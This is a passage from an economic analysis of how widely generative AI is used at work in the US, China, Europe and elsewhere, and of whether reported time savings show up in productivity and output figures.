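Bick and colleagues describe adoption among workers as "widespread but shallow". They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI helped with. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI. But the task where AI use was most common was reading documents for technical information, and only 61% of the people who did that task used AI for it. Clerical workers used AI less than earlier studies of its abilities had predicted. Bick and colleagues suggest rules on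 private data and modest technical skills as possible reasons.

They also found that people who use AI for one task tend to use it for others, perhaps because learning the first use makes later ones easier. If so, people could come to use AI for more tasks without any help from governments. Employers also matter. In a Danish study by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 83% of workers in exposed occupations used chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 47% where they didn't.

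### Hours of use and time saved

Most of the growth in AI use at work has come from new users. The share of American workers who had used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% over about the same period. Together, these figures suggest that the share of work hours in which weekly users used AI grew by only about a tenth on average. This agrees with Bick and colleagues, who found that average hours of AI use among people who used it for work had been flat since November 2024.

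In a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, only 28% used AI in their jobs daily or weekly (Tom's Hardware, *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*).

Averages don't show how widely AI use varies between firms. At the 10% of companies that use OpenAI's products most, the models generate 8.3 times as much text and code per active user as at a typical company, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026). This measures only how much the models produce, and a company could generate a lot of text that nobody needs.

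The Real-Time Population Survey also asks people who used AI for work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* estimates from the answers that AI saved 1.4% of all American work hours at the end of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The 2.2% figure amounts to about 20 minutes saved for every hour of AI use, since people used AI in 6.3% of work hours.

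If workers turned all the time they saved into output, AI would have added roughly 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth since late 2024. (This uses the conversion in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, where saving 1.4% of hours could raise productivity by 1.1%.) Crafts estimates that steam added about as much to annual growth in its best decades, some 80 years after Watt's patent. But the time savings are based on workers' guesses of how long their work would have taken without AI, and workers may spend the saved time on breaks, low-value work or checking the AI's mistakes.

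### What happens to output

Studies of finished work have found much smaller effects from AI than studies of individual tasks. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang tracked software developers as they adopted AI tools. Coding activity rose by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Much of this difference could arise because writing code is only one part of producing software. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, matching the 180% increase. The writing then takes 13% of the original total time, while design, testing and review still take 64%. The whole release takes 77% as long as before, so a team can produce 30% more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the gain would be only 56% unless the other work also got faster. This calculation is an illustration,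 and some of the extra coding activity probably produced less useful code.

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, accountants and software developers, and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1% or 2%. The records don't measure output, so some benefits could have gone to employers as profit or to workers as easier days. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents could work on a task for hours.

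Executives report similar results for whole firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed thousands of them in four countries. About 70% of firms used AI, but around 80% reported no effect on productivity, according to TBPN Digest's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026). The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, but expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Businesses in the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* were more positive and said AI was helping them produce more with the same staff.

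### The productivity figures

American output per hour grew by a little over 2% in 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that AI's benefits were becoming visible, and estimated that output per hour had grown by about 2.7% in 2025. His estimate assumed strong economic growth in the fourth quarter, but official figures later showed that growth was much weaker.

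The remaining improvement may have little to do with AI. Productivity also grew by more than 2% in 2024, when fewer people used AI and the models could do less. Productivity growth often varies by a percentage point or more from year to year, for example when firms delay hiring or cut their least productive work. An effect of 0.4 points a year would be hard to distinguish from this variation, so the aggregate figures can't show whether the time savings that workers report are real.

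Differences between industries should be more informative, as they were for electric motors in the 1920s. A March 2026 working paper from the Atlanta Fed, described by TechInformed, found gains that varied by sector and were expected to be larger in finance and highly skilled services. However, firms that expect to grow may also adopt AI sooner. Brynjolfsson has argued that measured productivity can fall at first, because staff spend time on training and redesign that official statistics don't count as investment. This could explain why AI's effects aren't visible yet, but it would also make a disappointing technology hard to recognise.

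### Users and firms in China

The China Internet Network Information Center, which produces the official count of the country's internet users, surveys people aged six and over by telephone. It estimated that China had 249 million users of generative AI in December 2024, 515 million in June 2025 and 602 million in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population. In the US, 55.9% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2025. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because China's figure is a share of the whole population, including small children and the elderly.

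There is less good information about Chinese firms. China doesn't seem to publish anything like the Census Bureau's survey, in which a random sample of businesses of all sizes answers the same question every two weeks. The most widely quoted independent comparison is a 2024 survey of 1,600 decision-makers worldwide for the American software company SAS. In China, 83% said their organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% in the US. But 24% of the Americans said they had fully implemented it, compared with 19% of the Chinese. SAS sells AI software, and the people it interviewed were responsible for AI or data at their organisations, so both countries' figures are probably far higher than they would be for the average firm.

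China may therefore lead in first use and the US in depth of use, which would fit Ding's view that China is weaker at diffusion. But the survey is too old and its sample too selective to be strong evidence, and it can't show whether AI Plus has helped Chinese factories since.

### Before and after the two programmes

If the American AI Action Plan or China's AI Plus sped up the spread of AI, the adoption curve should have become steeper after the summer of 2025.

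| Users | Slope b before | Slope b after |
|---|---|---|
| US adults under 65 | 0.40 (August 2024 to August 2025) | 0.40 (August 2025 to May 2026) |
| US firms | A little over 0.5 (year to September 2025, old question) | About 0.5 (November 2025 to October 2026, new question) |
| Chinese population | 2.0 (December 2024 to June 2025) | 0.5 (June to December 2025) |

The trend in American adoption didn't change. The earlier figure for firms comes from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), which reports that the adoption rate measured by the old survey question grew by 68% in a year. Sampling error could hide a change of a third or more in how fast adoption grew among adults, so the plan may still have had a modest effect. Much of the plan also concerned data centres and government agencies, where these surveys wouldn't detect effects quickly.

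In China, the number of AI users grew fastest before the AI Plus programme. It doubled in the first half of 2025, after DeepSeek released R1 and large internet companies added it to apps that people already used. It then grew by only 17% in the second half. The DeepSeek boom would have faded anyway, so the slowdown doesn't mean that AI Plus slowed adoption. Half a year is also too short to judge a programme aimed at industry.

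### Countries outside the rivalry

Several countries that aren't competing for leadership in AI use it at least as much as the US does. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 46% in Norway and 28% in the US. The American figure is half the Real-Time Population Survey's. Microsoft infers use from activity on devices it can observe and adjusts for how common those devices are, a method that may undercount use more in some countries than in others. The Emirati and Singaporean governments have promoted AI heavily, which suggests that a government can encourage adoption without being one of the two main rivals.

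European firms are adopting AI about as fast as American ones. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 13.5% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025, which implies a slope of about 0.47. In Denmark, the share rose from 28% to 42%. Eurostat leaves out the smallest businesses and gives the rest a list of technologies that includes older kinds of AI, so its levels aren't comparable with the Census Bureau's. Growth rates are more comparable, though they could also reflect changes in what firms recognise as AI.

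Surveys of workers put the US ahead of Europe in AI adoption, while surveys of firms put Europe ahead (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*). In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) trace an important part of the differences in adoption to the make-up of each country's workforce and firms. Adoption is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use AI, and none of these explanations depends on rivalry with another country.

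These comparisons can test only whether rivalry speeds up adoption inside the competing countries. If rivalry made models better or cheaper, people in Denmark and Singapore would benefit too, since they use the same products.
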